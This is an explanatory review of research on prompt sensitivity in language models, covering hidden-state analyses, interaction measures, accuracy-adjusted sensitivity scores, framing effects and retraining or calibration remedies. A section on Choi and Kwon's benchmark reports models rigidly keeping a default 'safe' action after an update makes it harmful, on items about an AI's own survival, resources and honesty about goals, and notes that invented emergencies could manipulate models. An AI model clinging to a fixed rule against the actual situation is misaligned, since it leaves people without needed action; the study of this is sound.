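*Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction* (2026) sets out a test for systems that extract data from medical records. The test compares how often paraphrases flip a prediction with the size of the model's prediction set, a list of possible answers long enough to include the right one with a chosen probability. If most flips occur where the sets are large, ordinary estimates of uncertainty already capture much of the instability. If instability and uncertainty show little or no correlation, developers need to measure and improve the two separately.

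### How far apart two prompts end up inside a model

Confidence doesn't explain why rewording changes the probabilities. In *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, Yang Liu and Chenhui Chu look for the cause in a model's hidden states. A hidden state is a list of numbers that represents the text at a given point in the model. Each layer updates it, and the last layer's version determines the probabilities of the next token.

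Two prompts with the same meaning produce two hidden states. Call the difference between them Δh. The gradient g describes how strongly the log probability of the correct answer responds to a small change in each number of the hidden state. A first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a curve by a straight line, gives

change in log probability ≈ g · Δh

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then sets a limit on the change:

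|change in log probability| ≤ length of g × length of Δh

For example, if g has a length of 0.05 and the two hidden states are 10 apart, the log probability can change by at most 0.5, so rewording can multiply or divide the probability by at most about 1.65.

Liu and Chu calculated this limit for 11 models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen1.5 and Llama 3.2 families, none larger than 4 billion parameters. In Llama3.2-3B, the distance between the hidden states grew from almost 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank, but not by enough to compensate, so the limit rose. An image classifier, by contrast, moved pictures of the same kind of object closer together in most of its layers. Liu and Chu conclude that language models are sensitive because they don't move prompts with the same meaning closer together.

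The results for Llama and the image classifier aren't directly comparable, because their distances are on different scales. Liu and Chu rescaled the image data to a standard length, so no two pictures could be more than 2 apart. Distances in Llama reach 70, so they can't have rescaled its hidden states in the same way. Hidden states often get longer from layer to layer, and that alone increases the distances between them. The limit is less affected, because longer hidden states tend to have smaller gradients.

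The probability may also change very little even when the limit is high. If Δh points in a direction that doesn't affect the answer, the probability stays the same however long Δh is. The limit is only approximate when the hidden states are far apart, because the Taylor expansion leaves out curvature.

To test whether the distance causes sensitivity, Liu and Chu replaced one prompt's hidden state with the other's partway through the model. In Qwen1.5-4B, the log probability of the correct answer to a science question normally differed by 2.49 on average between prompts, a factor of about 12 in probability. This difference fell to 1.66 when they replaced the hidden state a quarter of the way through, 1.06 halfway through, and 0.73 three quarters of the way through, a factor of about 2. The same happened in all 11 models.

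This confirms that the effect of wording passes through the hidden states. But some reduction in sensitivity was almost certain, because once two prompts have the same hidden state, the remaining layers are less likely to process them differently. The experiment doesn't show why differently worded prompts produce more distant hidden states in some models than in others.

Liu and Chu also report that the limit correlates strongly with PSS. Within each family, models with a higher average limit tended to have a higher PSS. But each family has only two or three sizes, and a straight line fits any two points perfectly. Larger models in a family are also usually more accurate, so differences in ability could contribute to the pattern.

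The distance also depended on the kind of change. Typing errors usually moved the hidden states furthest, followed by stray spaces, capitals and punctuation, and then by paraphrases. Liu and Chu think this is because a typo splits a word into different tokens, while a paraphrase keeps most of the tokens. The paper's main text says that inserting or rearranging words in a template moves the hidden states further than replacing a word with a synonym, but the appendix says the opposite.

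### Templates and questions

Liu and Chu next asked whether the template or the question influences a model's output more. They combined 12 templates from *ProSA* with 500 questions from each dataset and recorded the logit of the next token, the raw score that the model converts into a probability. They used regression to divide the variation in these scores between templates and questions. In nine of the eleven models, the template accounted for more of the variation.

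The way the templates end is a simpler explanation for this than the idea that the models make little use of the questions. Some templates end with "Answer:", which makes a letter such as "B" the natural next token. Others end with the last option, so the model may begin a sentence instead, and the scores of all the letters fall together, whatever the question.

Liu and Chu also found that the log probabilities of correct and incorrect options changed by similar amounts between prompts. If both fall by 3, for example, the gap between them stays the same, and so does the choice. The template may therefore mostly affect the form of the answer. Hua and colleagues make the same argument about scoring by option probabilities.

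### Instability behind an unchanged answer

In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Ruiyang Qin and colleagues examine how words combine to produce an answer. In the sentence "He is a green hand", for example, the words "green" and "hand" together mean a beginner, which neither means alone. The researchers measure such an effect by hiding words from the model and recording v, the log-odds of the correct answer. For two words,

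interaction = v(both) − v(first only) − v(second only) + v(neither)

Suppose v is 1.5 with both words, 0.2 with only "green", 0.1 with only "hand" and 0 with neither. The interaction is 1.2, so most of the effect comes from the combination. The same method works for larger groups of words, but the number of versions to test doubles with each added word, reaching 1,024 for a ten-word question.

The researchers then change the template slightly, for example from "Answers" to "ANSWERS", and check whether the interactions within the question stay the same. If an interaction has a strength of a with one template and b with the other, its instability is

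|a − b| ÷ [(|a| + |b|) ÷ 2]

The instability is 0 if the interaction doesn't change and 2 if it reverses sign. One test question asks which animal does not lay eggs. The interaction between "lay" and "eggs" went from 0.62 to 0.61, an instability of 0.03. The interaction between "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" went from 0.52 to −0.06, an instability of 2. Interaction-based Prompt Sensitivity (IPS) is the average instability of all interactions that are strong under at least one of the two templates.

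Qin and colleagues calculated IPS for 50 open models using five nearly identical templates. On ARC, IPS ranged from 1.27 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 1.75 for the base model Mistral-7B-v0.3. Even 1.27 is high, equivalent to making every interaction more than four times stronger or weaker. About half of the strong interactions changed sign when the answer changed, and most strong interactions were unstable even when the answer stayed the same.

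So a template can change a good deal inside a model without changing its answer. This is evidence that sensitivity isn't just due to near-ties, because the instability appears even when the answer doesn't flip. Its practical importance is less clear, because changes that cancel out don't affect the user, and the formula counts a reversal from 0.52 to −0.06 the same as one from 0.52 to −0.52.

The researchers found four things that lowered IPS: instruction tuning, larger model size, solved examples in the prompt, and a "dense" design, in which the whole network processes every token. In each case, the improvement came mainly from interactions between a few words, while interactions between many words remained unstable.

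Instruction tuning, larger size and solved examples usually make a model more accurate as well. Qin and colleagues don't adjust IPS for accuracy, so it may partly measure ability. If a model doesn't understand a question, its interactions may be mostly noise, which changes easily.

The difference between dense and mixture-of-experts models is harder to explain by ability. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion. Its instruction-tuned version had an IPS of 1.58, compared with 1.48 for the dense Qwen3-4B, although the larger model generally scores higher on benchmarks. The mixture-of-experts model had the higher IPS in all four pairs that Qin and colleagues matched for active parameters. They suggest that a small change in the template may send the text to different parts of the network.

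The study also casts doubt on distance between hidden states as a measure of sensitivity. In 15 pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, the instruction-tuned model had lower IPS in 14 but a smaller distance between final hidden states in only nine. Liu and Chu's limit also includes the gradient, so this criticism applies mainly to their comparisons of distance alone.

### Knowing the answer but missing the task

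A model may also fail because the prompt doesn't make the task clear enough to the model. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared prompts that describe a task with prompts that only give examples. One prompt might ask for the capital of Japan, while another gives "England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:" for the model to complete.

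The researchers looked at attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from one word to another. The output of some heads, when translated into words, described the task. One produced "cities" for prompts about capitals, and others produced "opposite" and "reverse" for prompts about opposites. The researchers call these "lexical task heads". Other heads then retrieve the answer itself, such as "Tokyo".

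In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an average of 73% of a task's lexical task heads were the same for both styles of prompt, but prompts differed in how strongly they activated them. Prompts that led to a correct answer activated more of these heads, and more strongly, than prompts that failed. Adding examples to the prompt also strengthened their activation, which may be one reason examples improve accuracy.

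To check whether weak activation causes errors, Yang and colleagues took the average activity of these heads from successful prompts, amplified it and inserted it into failed ones. This corrected some of the answers, so the model must already have been able to retrieve them.

In other cases, a prompt activated the wrong task. The researchers gave the model the examples "Siri: Apple" and "Hwasong-6: North Korea" and asked it to complete "Bluesmobile", a car from the film *The Blues Brothers*. They wanted the manufacturer, Dodge, but the model answered "America". North Korea both makes the Hwasong-6 missile and is the country it comes from, so the example fits naming the manufacturer or naming the country. Prompts with this example activated the heads for naming a manufacturer less and those for naming a country more.

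These experiments separate sensitivity from knowledge, since a model can have learned an answer and still fail to give it. But they don't fully separate sensitivity from ability, because interpreting a prompt is also an ability. The prompts also differ from each other much more than two paraphrases do, and the one about the Bluesmobile is ambiguous even to a person.

The heads account for only part of the behaviour. Activating them recovered between 10% and 90% of the model's performance, depending on the task, and most of the tasks were as simple as naming a capital. Yang and colleagues explain why one prompt works better than another in the same model, but not why one model is more sensitive than another.

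### Comparing models after adjusting for accuracy

A simple way to separate sensitivity from ability is to divide a model's PSS by the highest PSS possible at its accuracy. The next table gives this adjusted score for the HumanEval results in *ProSA*. It also shows how often a model that solves a problem with one random prompt fails with another, and how often a model that fails with one prompt succeeds with another. The last three columns are calculated from the published accuracy and PSS, and Zhuo and colleagues do not report them.

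| Model | Accuracy | PSS ÷ highest possible PSS | Solved, then failed | Failed, then solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79.8% | 0.43 | 9% | 37% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76.4% | 0.36 | 9% | 30% |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 57.9% | 0.28 | 13% | 18% |
| Llama3-8B | 54.7% | 0.18 | 9% | 11% |
| Llama3-70B | 70.8% | 0.16 | 5% | 12% |

The two rates follow from the definition of PSS, which is the probability that exactly one of two random prompts gives a correct answer. The correct answer is equally likely to come first or second. With an accuracy of p, this means that

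solved, then failed = PSS ÷ 2p

failed, then solved = PSS ÷ [2(1 − p)]

Accuracy does not determine sensitivity, since models with similar accuracy can have very different adjusted scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama3-70B are less than 6 points apart in accuracy, but Claude's adjusted score is more than twice as high. HumanEval has 164 problems, so each PSS has a standard error of at most about 0.02. Chance in the choice of problems could explain the small difference between the two Llama models, but the difference between GPT-4o and Llama3-70B is too large for that.

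The table also shows why GPT-4o's adjusted score is high. GPT-4o was about as likely as Llama3-8B to fail a problem it had solved with another prompt, but over three times as likely to solve one it had failed. This fits the description of GPT-4o as an "unstable genius". A user who tries a second prompt after a failure would benefit from this kind of sensitivity.

*Same Question, Different Answers* measures similar rates directly, reporting how often a paraphrase turns a correct answer into a wrong one and how often it does the reverse. It also counts how often the paraphrases produce different results, separately for questions the model originally got right and those it got wrong. These figures show whether a model is losing correct answers or gaining new ones.

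The adjusted score doesn't prove that GPT-4o is more easily swayed by wording. Suppose one model always solves 80% of problems and never solves the rest. Another always solves 60% and has an even chance of solving each of the others. Both have an accuracy of 80%, but their adjusted scores are 0 and 0.63. The difference might arise only because more of the problems are near the limit of the second model's ability.

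Random variation could also affect the results. Commercial models sometimes give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature 0, which would raise the scores of GPT-4o and Claude. The table also covers only five models on one programming test, so the order might be different on another task.

A better test would compare models on questions where the gap in probability between their top two answers is the same, and measure how much rewording changes that gap. POSIX comes close, but it also counts changes in the form of an answer. Excluding those would require looking only at the probabilities of the competing answers.

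### Model size

Larger models are usually more capable, so if sensitivity is only a sign of weakness, it should fall as models grow. Jeong concludes from the Temperament Index that it doesn't. Among the nine instruction-tuned models, the rank correlation between size and the published Reactivity scores is −0.22, but with so few models, the true value could be anywhere from about −0.8 to 0.5. The models also have only 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, a narrow range for detecting an effect of size.

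*ProSA* doesn't adjust its mixed results on model size for accuracy. The Qwen1.5 models had similar PSS despite very different sizes. But if the larger models were right more often on the easier tests, their highest possible PSS was lower, so the same PSS would mean a higher adjusted score.

The clearest evidence that size matters comes from the study of 50 models, in which Qin and colleagues report that IPS generally falls as models in the same series get larger. In the Qwen2.5 series, it fell at every step, from 1.68 at 0.5 billion parameters to 1.27 at 72 billion. But Qwen3-8B was slightly more sensitive than Qwen3-4B, and IPS hardly changed between the OLMo-2 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters.

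Their published scores can also be compared across families. Among the 28 dense instruction-tuned models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the rank correlation between size and IPS is −0.74. Among the 12 within Jeong's size range, it is only −0.32. Jeong could therefore have missed a real effect by testing only small models. But IPS measures changes inside a model and the published Reactivity scores measure changes in the length of its answers, so the two could also depend on size differently.

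The effect of model size may also depend on the kind of change to the prompt. The templates behind these scores differ only in capitals, colons and option markers. When Romanou and colleagues introduced typos and split words, larger models lost almost as much accuracy as smaller ones.

Size also leaves much of the variation in IPS unexplained. The nine dense instruction-tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters range from 1.37 for Qwen2-7B to 1.69 for Llama-2-7B, a slightly larger gap than between the 7- and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. More capable models don't always have a lower IPS either. Qwen2.5-7B generally does better on benchmarks than its predecessor, Qwen2-7B, but its IPS is higher, at 1.57.

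## When should an answer change with the wording?

A model that gave every user the same reply would have no prompt sensitivity, but it would be useless. The argument that prompts with the same meaning should get equally good answers is incomplete, because users also need answers to change when the question does. Jeong claims that neither high nor low Reactivity is better, but that leaves open which changes are good.

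Whether a changed answer is an error depends on what the new prompt adds. It can add new facts about the case, a different request, or clues about who is asking. New facts can change which answer is correct, but clues about the person asking usually justify only a different way of explaining the same answer.

### Tone and facts

Kunievsky and Evans (2025), in *Measuring (a Sufficient) World Model in LLMs*, tested models with a question about prednisone, a steroid. The user takes 20 mg a day, or 40 mg when symptoms get worse, and asks how long the supply will last. Suppose the user has 600 mg. If every day is a good day, the supply lasts 30 days. A bad day uses as much as two good ones, so

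days of supply = 30 − number of bad days

The supply therefore lasts between 15 and 30 days. This table shows how the answer should respond to some invented changes to the prompt.

| Change to the prompt | What can change | What should stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| The user writes casually, with typos | Tone and length | The estimate of 15 to 30 days |
| The user asks from a hospital pharmacy | Vocabulary and amount of explanation | The estimate of 15 to 30 days |
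| The user adds that every day is now a bad day | The estimate, which becomes 15 days | The method of calculation |
| The user has 300 mg | The estimate, which becomes 7.5 to 15 days | The method of calculation |

The first two changes should affect the tone but not the facts, though the answers can still differ in what they include. A patient may need a warning not to stop taking prednisone suddenly without medical advice. A pharmacist already knows this, so it is reasonable to leave the warning out. But telling one reader that stopping suddenly is safe and the other that it isn't would be a contradiction.

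Kunievsky and Evans suggest that models may get this wrong because, in the text they learn from, writing style often goes together with the writer's mood, personality or purpose. A model can therefore learn to associate a casual style with different answers, even when the question is the same. Style may indicate how much explanation a reader wants, but it has no bearing on how long the tablets will last. Kunievsky and Evans also warn that phrasing often varies with dialect and education, so a model that responds to it too strongly can put some groups at a disadvantage.

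### Separating purpose from phrasing

Kunievsky and Evans set two conditions for a good model. Prompts with the same purpose should produce the same distribution of answers, and prompts with different purposes should produce different ones. To measure how well a model does this, they divide the variance of its numerical answers into three parts:

total variance = variance between purposes + variance between phrasings of the same purpose + variance between repeats of the same prompt

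The last two parts are averages over all the purposes. Dividing each part by the total gives purpose sensitivity, articulation sensitivity (sensitivity to phrasing) and model uncertainty, which add up to 1. A further measure leaves out the uncertainty:

meaningful variability share = purpose sensitivity ÷ (purpose sensitivity + articulation sensitivity)

Suppose a model answers the prednisone question many times for two quantities, each in two phrasings, with these average estimates in days:

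| | Phrasing 1 | Phrasing 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 mg | 14 | 16 | 15 |
| 600 mg | 28 | 32 | 30 |

The two averages are each 7.5 days from their midpoint, so the variance between purposes is 7.5², or 56.25. The variance between phrasings is 1 for the smaller quantity and 4 for the larger, an average of 2.5. If repeats of the same prompt have a standard deviation of 4 days, they add a variance of 16. Purpose then accounts for 75% of the total, phrasing for 3% and uncertainty for 21%. The meaningful variability share is 96%.

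Kunievsky and Evans applied this method to 15 tasks in health, logistics, finance, travel and social planning. They needed prompts with the same purpose but very different wording, so GPT-4o-mini translated each question through two other languages and back into English. At least one of the languages was Chinese, Japanese or Arabic, which differ greatly from English in structure. GPT-4o-mini also checked that the meaning had not changed. From 500 paraphrases, the researchers chose the 50 that differed most from one another.

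Each task had three versions with different purposes, for example with a different number of deliveries in each. Each version had 50 phrasings, and each model answered every phrasing 50 times, for a total of 7,500 answers per task. The models answered in free text at temperature 1, and GPT-4o-mini extracted the number from each answer. The tested models were Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters and Gemma models with 12 and 27 billion.

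Model uncertainty made up the largest part of the variance for all five models. This is unsurprising because the questions left room for different assumptions. Purpose sensitivity was lowest for the two smallest models and generally highest for the largest. Larger models were also slightly more sensitive to phrasing. The 70-billion-parameter model had the highest share of meaningful variability in every area except personal finance, but its lead was modest.

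In one of the logistics tasks, a test of sensitivity to phrasing alone would have favored the less useful model. The task asked how many 10-foot trucks a user should rent to move a given number of boxes. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, phrasing accounted for only about 0.4% of the variance, but the model's estimate hardly changed when the number of boxes went up. The 70-billion-parameter model was more sensitive to phrasing, but it recommended more trucks for more boxes.

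The percentages depend on how different the purposes are. If the invented test compared 300 mg with 320 mg, the correct averages would be only a day apart, and the variance between purposes would fall to 0.25. With a phrasing variance of 1, the meaningful variability share would be 20% instead of 96%, even though the model was the same. Scores from different tasks are therefore hard to compare.

The method also doesn't check whether answers are correct, because Kunievsky and Evans wanted to measure consistency separately from knowledge. So a model that gave shorter estimates for larger supplies of prednisone could still have high purpose sensitivity. A tester needs an answer key to find out whether answers respond to the purpose correctly.

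### Prompts that change how a model treats a task

Some prompts keep the question and the possible answers the same but emphasize one of those answers. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*, describe three ways in which a prompt can influence a model, with terms from cognitive semantics, the study of how language shapes the way people understand a situation:

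- A frame sets the standard for a judgement, for example by asking whether two statements conflict.
- Salience is how prominent a piece of information is, which a prompt can alter by asking for evidence against a claim.
- Construal is what kind of problem the task appears to be, such as a comparison or a search for a connecting fact.

Kim and colleagues tested each with a different benchmark on three small models: SmolLM2-1.7B, Qwen3-4B and Mistral-7B. In the test of frames, the models read two sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B. The last three columns give the percentage of each type of pair that the model labelled correctly.

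| Emphasis of the prompt | Overall accuracy | Follows | Contradicts | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.8% | 87.4% | 80.7% | 89.2% |
| Whether it follows | 83.0% | 88.0% | 69.3% | 91.6% |
| Whether it contradicts | 86.4% | 77.8% | 97.0% | 84.4% |
| Whether the answer is uncertain | 75.4% | 75.4% | 53.6% | 97.0% |

The correct label for each pair was the same under all four prompts, but Qwen changed its label at least once for 24% of the pairs, Mistral for 35%, and SmolLM2 for 57%. Most changes went in the direction the prompt emphasized. Mistral was a partial exception, because it chose "follows" slightly less often when the prompt emphasized that relation.

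Kim and colleagues argue that researchers should look at the direction of such changes and not only at whether accuracy rises. The contradiction prompt, for example, had little effect on Qwen's overall accuracy, but the model found more of the real contradictions and made more mistakes on the other pairs. An editor checking a contract for inconsistencies might welcome this, since a false alarm does less harm than a missed contradiction.

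The same change is harmful if the user didn't intend it. Someone who happens to mention contradictions while asking for a neutral judgement would get more false alarms. A predictable change can also make the results worse, as the uncertainty prompt did for Qwen.

In the test of salience, models judged whether evidence supported a claim, refuted it or was insufficient. When the prompt emphasized refuting evidence, Mistral recognized 30% of the refuted claims, up from 11%. But it recognized only 38% of the supported ones, down from 71%, and selected irrelevant evidence more often. Construal had weaker effects. On questions that required several facts, the prompts mostly changed which supporting facts the models selected, and the direction of the change varied between models.

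Kim and colleagues wrote a small set of prompts by hand, and they acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of a frame from the effect of its wording. To do that, they would need several paraphrases of each prompt, like the reworded controls for alignment tests.

### How people respond to reworded instructions

Human readers can help decide whether a change to a prompt alters its meaning. In *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, Li, Papay and Klinger (2025) gave people and models the same text classification tasks with the same changes to the instructions.

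Before the test, the researchers sorted the changes into two groups. They expected the first group, which included typos, synonyms, capital letters, punctuation and the order of the labels, to have little effect on people. They expected a larger effect from the second, which included new sets of labels, added definitions, requests for an explanation and emotional phrases such as "Respond fast!"

Five open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters rated offensiveness and politeness, detected irony and classified emotions. Each model answered 100 times for every combination of text and instruction. The human study covered offensiveness and emotion, and used about a tenth of the texts and ten versions of the instructions for each task. Ten people in the United States labelled each text under each version.

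New labels and label formats had a relatively large effect on both people and models. Typos and reversed label order affected people less than they affected models.

The design limits the comparison. The study may overstate how much the wording affected people, because two groups of ten would give somewhat different answers even with identical instructions. Li and colleagues also chose six of the ten versions for each task by how much they had changed the models' answers, so these versions aren't a random sample of possible instructions.

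The results justify some of the models' variation but not all of it. If new labels also change people's answers, the labels may have changed the question. Someone who would call a remark "slightly offensive" has to choose another label if that one is removed. Variation caused by typos is harder to justify. If people give much the same answers despite the typos, the instructions were still clear enough, and a model that changes its answers has responded to something that doesn't matter.

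Even when people and models react the same way, the reaction can be a bias in both. A wrong answer to a factual question is still wrong if people often make the same mistake. Li and colleagues note that the order of options can affect people's survey answers. Survey designers try to prevent this, and they wouldn't accept it in a model just because it also happens in people.

Whether an answer should change with the wording also depends on what the model is used for. A researcher who uses a model to predict how people will answer a survey wants it to react to the wording as people do, because a model whose answers stayed the same would be less accurate.

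Psychology also has an example of sensitivity that brings both gains and losses. In a 2009 review, Jay Belsky and Michael Pluess argued that some children respond more strongly than others to both good and bad surroundings, which they call differential susceptibility. A child who suffers more than most from harsh parenting may also benefit more than most from supportive parenting. Jeong doesn't make this comparison, although it would support the idea that high sensitivity has advantages.

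For the comparison to hold, a sensitive model would have to lose more than other models from bad prompts and gain more from good ones. There is a hint of this in GPT-4o's results on a single programming test, HumanEval, where it often solved a problem with one prompt after failing with another. Developers can choose their prompts in a way that children can't choose their parents, so developers may be able to keep the gains and avoid many of the losses.

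### When the right answer changes

A model can also respond too little to new information. Choi and Kwon (2026), in *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks*, tested whether models change their choice of action when an update makes the usual safe choice harmful. For example, leaving a file server alone is normally safer, but if a malicious program is encrypting the files, waiting does more harm than stepping in.

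Each item has two versions with the same possible actions, and the second version adds the update. Choi and Kwon measure how often a model fails to adapt:

brittle safety rate = cases where the model keeps its original choice after the update ÷ cases where its original choice was correct

They tested 12 models on 351 safety items about an AI system's own survival, the use of limited resources, and honesty about its goals. For comparison, they made similar changes to 200 commonsense questions, half of them about social situations. The average rate was 32.4% for the safety items and 15.1% for the commonsense questions. The table shows some of the results.

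| Model | Safety items | Commonsense items |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 16.2% | 15.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17.2% | 8.4% |
| Grok 4.20 | 18.2% | 11.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.8% | 10.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.8% | 15.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77.6% | 21.8% |
| Average of all 12 models | 32.4% | 15.1% |

A high "brittle" rate means that a model responds too little to context, whereas studies such as *Brittlebench* use the same word for models that respond too much to irrelevant changes. A developer who tried to reduce "brittleness" without checking the definition could therefore make one of these problems worse.

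Models that did well on the original items could still fail this way. On the items about limited resources, the models chose the correct original action 93.8% of the time on average, but their brittle safety rate was 37.5%. Among models with over 90% accuracy on these items, the brittle safety rate ranged from 13.7% to 90.0%.

To find out why models kept the wrong action, Choi and Kwon had another model classify 121 explanations of failed answers from 11 models. Every explanation from ten of the models took the update into account, as did 59% of those from Llama 3.1 8B. In 76% of all the failures, the explanation ruled out that kind of action whatever the situation. Choi and Kwon conclude that most models understood the update but followed a fixed rule anyway.

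Some of this caution may be sensible outside the test. An update in a prompt is only a claim, and an attacker could invent an emergency to get a model to delete files. Some models rejected the update as false or manipulative. In the test the update is true, so keeping the original action is a mistake, but a model that learned to accept every such update might be easier to deceive.

The difference between safety and commonsense items may also have other causes. The tests have different numbers of options, and some updates may be more convincing than others. Human reviewers judged 94.3% of a sample of the changed items valid, so a small share of the apparent failures may come from faulty items.

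The results for Llama 3.1 8B suggest that a model can be both too rigid and too sensitive. Llama had the highest brittle safety rate, and it hardly changed its estimate of trucks when the number of boxes rose. Yet padding a prompt with extra characters sharply lowered its accuracy in *Brittlebench*. The model is Anchored on Jeong's Index, but these results fit Jeong's Erratic type better. The Erratic classification is tentative because the tests differ, and Choi and Kwon attribute the model's safety result to its limited ability.

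### Training models to ignore wording

A developer can try to reduce unwanted sensitivity by training a model on several wordings, or templates, of the same question. In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Sadrieh found that these templates can interfere with one another. During training, a gradient gives the direction and size of the change to each weight. Sadrieh calculated a separate gradient for each template in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and found that, for 57% of the weights, at least two gradients had opposite directions. Averaging the gradients cancelled about a fifth of their size.

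Sadrieh developed two methods that combine the gradients differently. The first, Prompt-TIES, has three steps:

1. For each template, it sets the smallest 20% of the changes to zero.
2. For each weight, it adds up the remaining changes and notes whether the total is positive or negative.
3. It averages only the changes that have the same sign as the total.

Suppose the changes to one weight from four templates are +0.5, +0.3, −0.6 and +0.1, and the first step removes the +0.1. The remaining changes add up to +0.2, so the method averages the two positive ones and changes the weight by +0.4. An ordinary average of all four would change it by only +0.075. The second method, Prompt-DARE, starts by removing a random 20% of the changes and enlarging the rest to compensate.

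Sadrieh compared these methods with three other approaches. The simplest mixes all the templates at random during training. Another penalizes differences in the model's output probabilities between wordings. The third trains the model to produce similar hidden states for different wordings of the same question, and more distant hidden states for different questions.

The study used four base models from the Llama and Qwen families, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Sadrieh trained them on up to 48 datasets and tested them on 11 datasets with new kinds of tasks. The main measure of sensitivity was how much a question's score varied between templates. It included only questions that the model got right with at least one template, so a model got no credit for failing consistently.

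On the two small models, the new methods roughly halved this variation compared with the other approaches. They lost some accuracy on the small Llama model but were the most accurate on the small Qwen model. The advantage disappeared on the two 8-billion-parameter models. Sadrieh had trained these with LoRA, which uses fewer computing resources by training a small set of added weights instead of changing all the original ones, and suspects that the gradients of these added weights are harder to combine.

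Random mixing gave the highest accuracy on three of the four models, but it didn't reliably reduce the variation.

More consistent answers weren't always more accurate. Sadrieh examined six questions on which the small Llama model had been especially unstable after training with random mixing. After training with Prompt-TIES, the model gave the same answer under every template for each of four questions, but one of those four answers was wrong.

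Training for consistency directly is hard, as the other two approaches show. Penalizing different output probabilities made the Llama models more consistent on familiar tasks, but much of this benefit disappeared on new ones. Rewarding similar hidden states wasn't reliable either. In a follow-up test on the two small models, Sadrieh applied the reward to the hidden state at the end of the prompt. The models then separated questions by meaning much more clearly, but their answers didn't become steadier, and the Qwen model lost 4.4 points of accuracy.

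This result is evidence against a simple version of Liu and Chu's explanation, that models are sensitive because they don't bring prompts with the same meaning closer together. Sadrieh's training brought such prompts closer together without making the answers more stable. The distance between hidden states may therefore be more a sign of sensitivity than a useful target for training.

### Remedies that work without retraining

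Developers who can't retrain a model can adjust its answers instead. *When Punctuation Matters* (Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of doing this with training, using eight open models of up to 9 billion parameters. The models answered questions from 52 tasks in ten formats, and each prompt normally included two solved examples.

The most successful method was batch calibration, which corrects a model's general preference for certain answers. It collects the results for a batch of questions and calculates

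corrected score = log probability of an option − average log probability of that option over the batch

The model's answer is then the option with the highest corrected score. If a new format makes "yes" more likely on every question, the average rises too, and subtracting it removes the effect.

The table compares three of the methods with the standard condition.

| Method | Models with a clearly smaller spread | Average accuracy | Main cost |
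|---|---|---|---|
| Batch calibration | 6 of 8 | Higher for all models | Needs option probabilities and works only when there are fixed options |
| Averaging probabilities over several formats | 4 of 8 | Lower | Runs the model once for each format |
| LoRA training on varied formats | 1 of 8, with a larger spread for one | Much higher | Needs training data with answers |

Penalizing a model for different outputs gave a larger spread and lower accuracy than ordinary LoRA training on varied formats. This fits Sadrieh's mixed results with a similar penalty.

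Batch calibration works badly when one answer really is more common than the others. Suppose most questions in a batch have the answer "yes", and the log probability of "yes" is on average 2 higher than that of "no". On one question it is only 1.5 higher, so the model gives "yes" a probability of about 82%. Calibration subtracts the average difference, which leaves "yes" 0.5 below "no" and changes the answer to "no". When Seleznyov and colleagues made one answer correct for 90% of the questions, batch calibration lost more performance than any other method.

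Seleznyov and colleagues also recommend comparing the probabilities of the options instead of having the model write its answer. Written answers varied more between formats for every model they tested. For Gemma 2 9B, the average standard deviation was about 16 points with written answers and 1.5 with option probabilities.

This appears to contradict Hua and colleagues, who found written answers more stable. The difference probably comes from the prompts and the scoring. Some of Hua and colleagues' templates asked for a full sentence, while Seleznyov and colleagues scored written answers by exact text matching. In both studies, the less stable method was the one that didn't suit the form of the answer.

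Seleznyov and colleagues also tested two larger models, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3, on ten of the tasks. Their average spreads were 3.2 and 4.5 points, compared with 16.1 for Llama 3.1 8B, although some tasks had spreads of 8 to 10 points. Taking the most common answer across several formats reduced the averages to 1.8 and 2.8 points, with almost no change in accuracy. This method doesn't need access to probabilities, but the developer has to pay for several answers to each question.

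### Whether these remedies reduce useful adaptation

Neither Sadrieh nor Seleznyov and colleagues measured whether their remedies made models worse at adapting their answers when they should. Seleznyov and colleagues changed only the format of the prompts. Sadrieh removed templates that changed the type of task and trained the models on templates that had the same expected answer. The tests didn't include updates that reverse the right answer or readers who need different explanations.

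The accuracy scores rule out the most extreme loss, in which a model ignores the questions altogether, because different questions have different answers and such a model would score badly. Some of Sadrieh's test templates also required a different form of answer, so a model had to adapt to score well. The results for uneven batches come closest to showing a loss, because batch calibration removed a preference for "yes" that was partly justified.

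The risk probably depends on the method. Penalizing differences in output probabilities discourages any difference between two replies, so it could suppress a suitable change of tone as well as a factual error. Prompt-TIES discards changes that conflict with the combined total, and these could include a useful lesson from one unusual wording. Taking the most common answer across several formats is less risky if the formats differ only in punctuation, but paraphrasing the prompt as well may remove clues about the reader.

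A researcher could check for such losses with Kunievsky and Evans' method by measuring the variance between purposes and the variance between phrasings before and after training. The variance between phrasings should fall, while the variance between purposes should stay about the same if the model's original answers were right.

The researcher would need to report both variances, not just the meaningful variability share. In the prednisone example, if training halved the variance between phrasings from 2.5 to 1.25 and the variance between purposes from 56.25 to about 28, the share would stay at 96%. But the average estimates for 300 mg and 600 mg, which should be 15 days apart, would be less than 11 days apart.

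A developer could also train for both goals by combining paraphrases that need the same answer with pairs like Choi and Kwon's, where a short addition changes the correct answer. Tone would need separate examples, with replies that state the same facts in ways that suit different readers.
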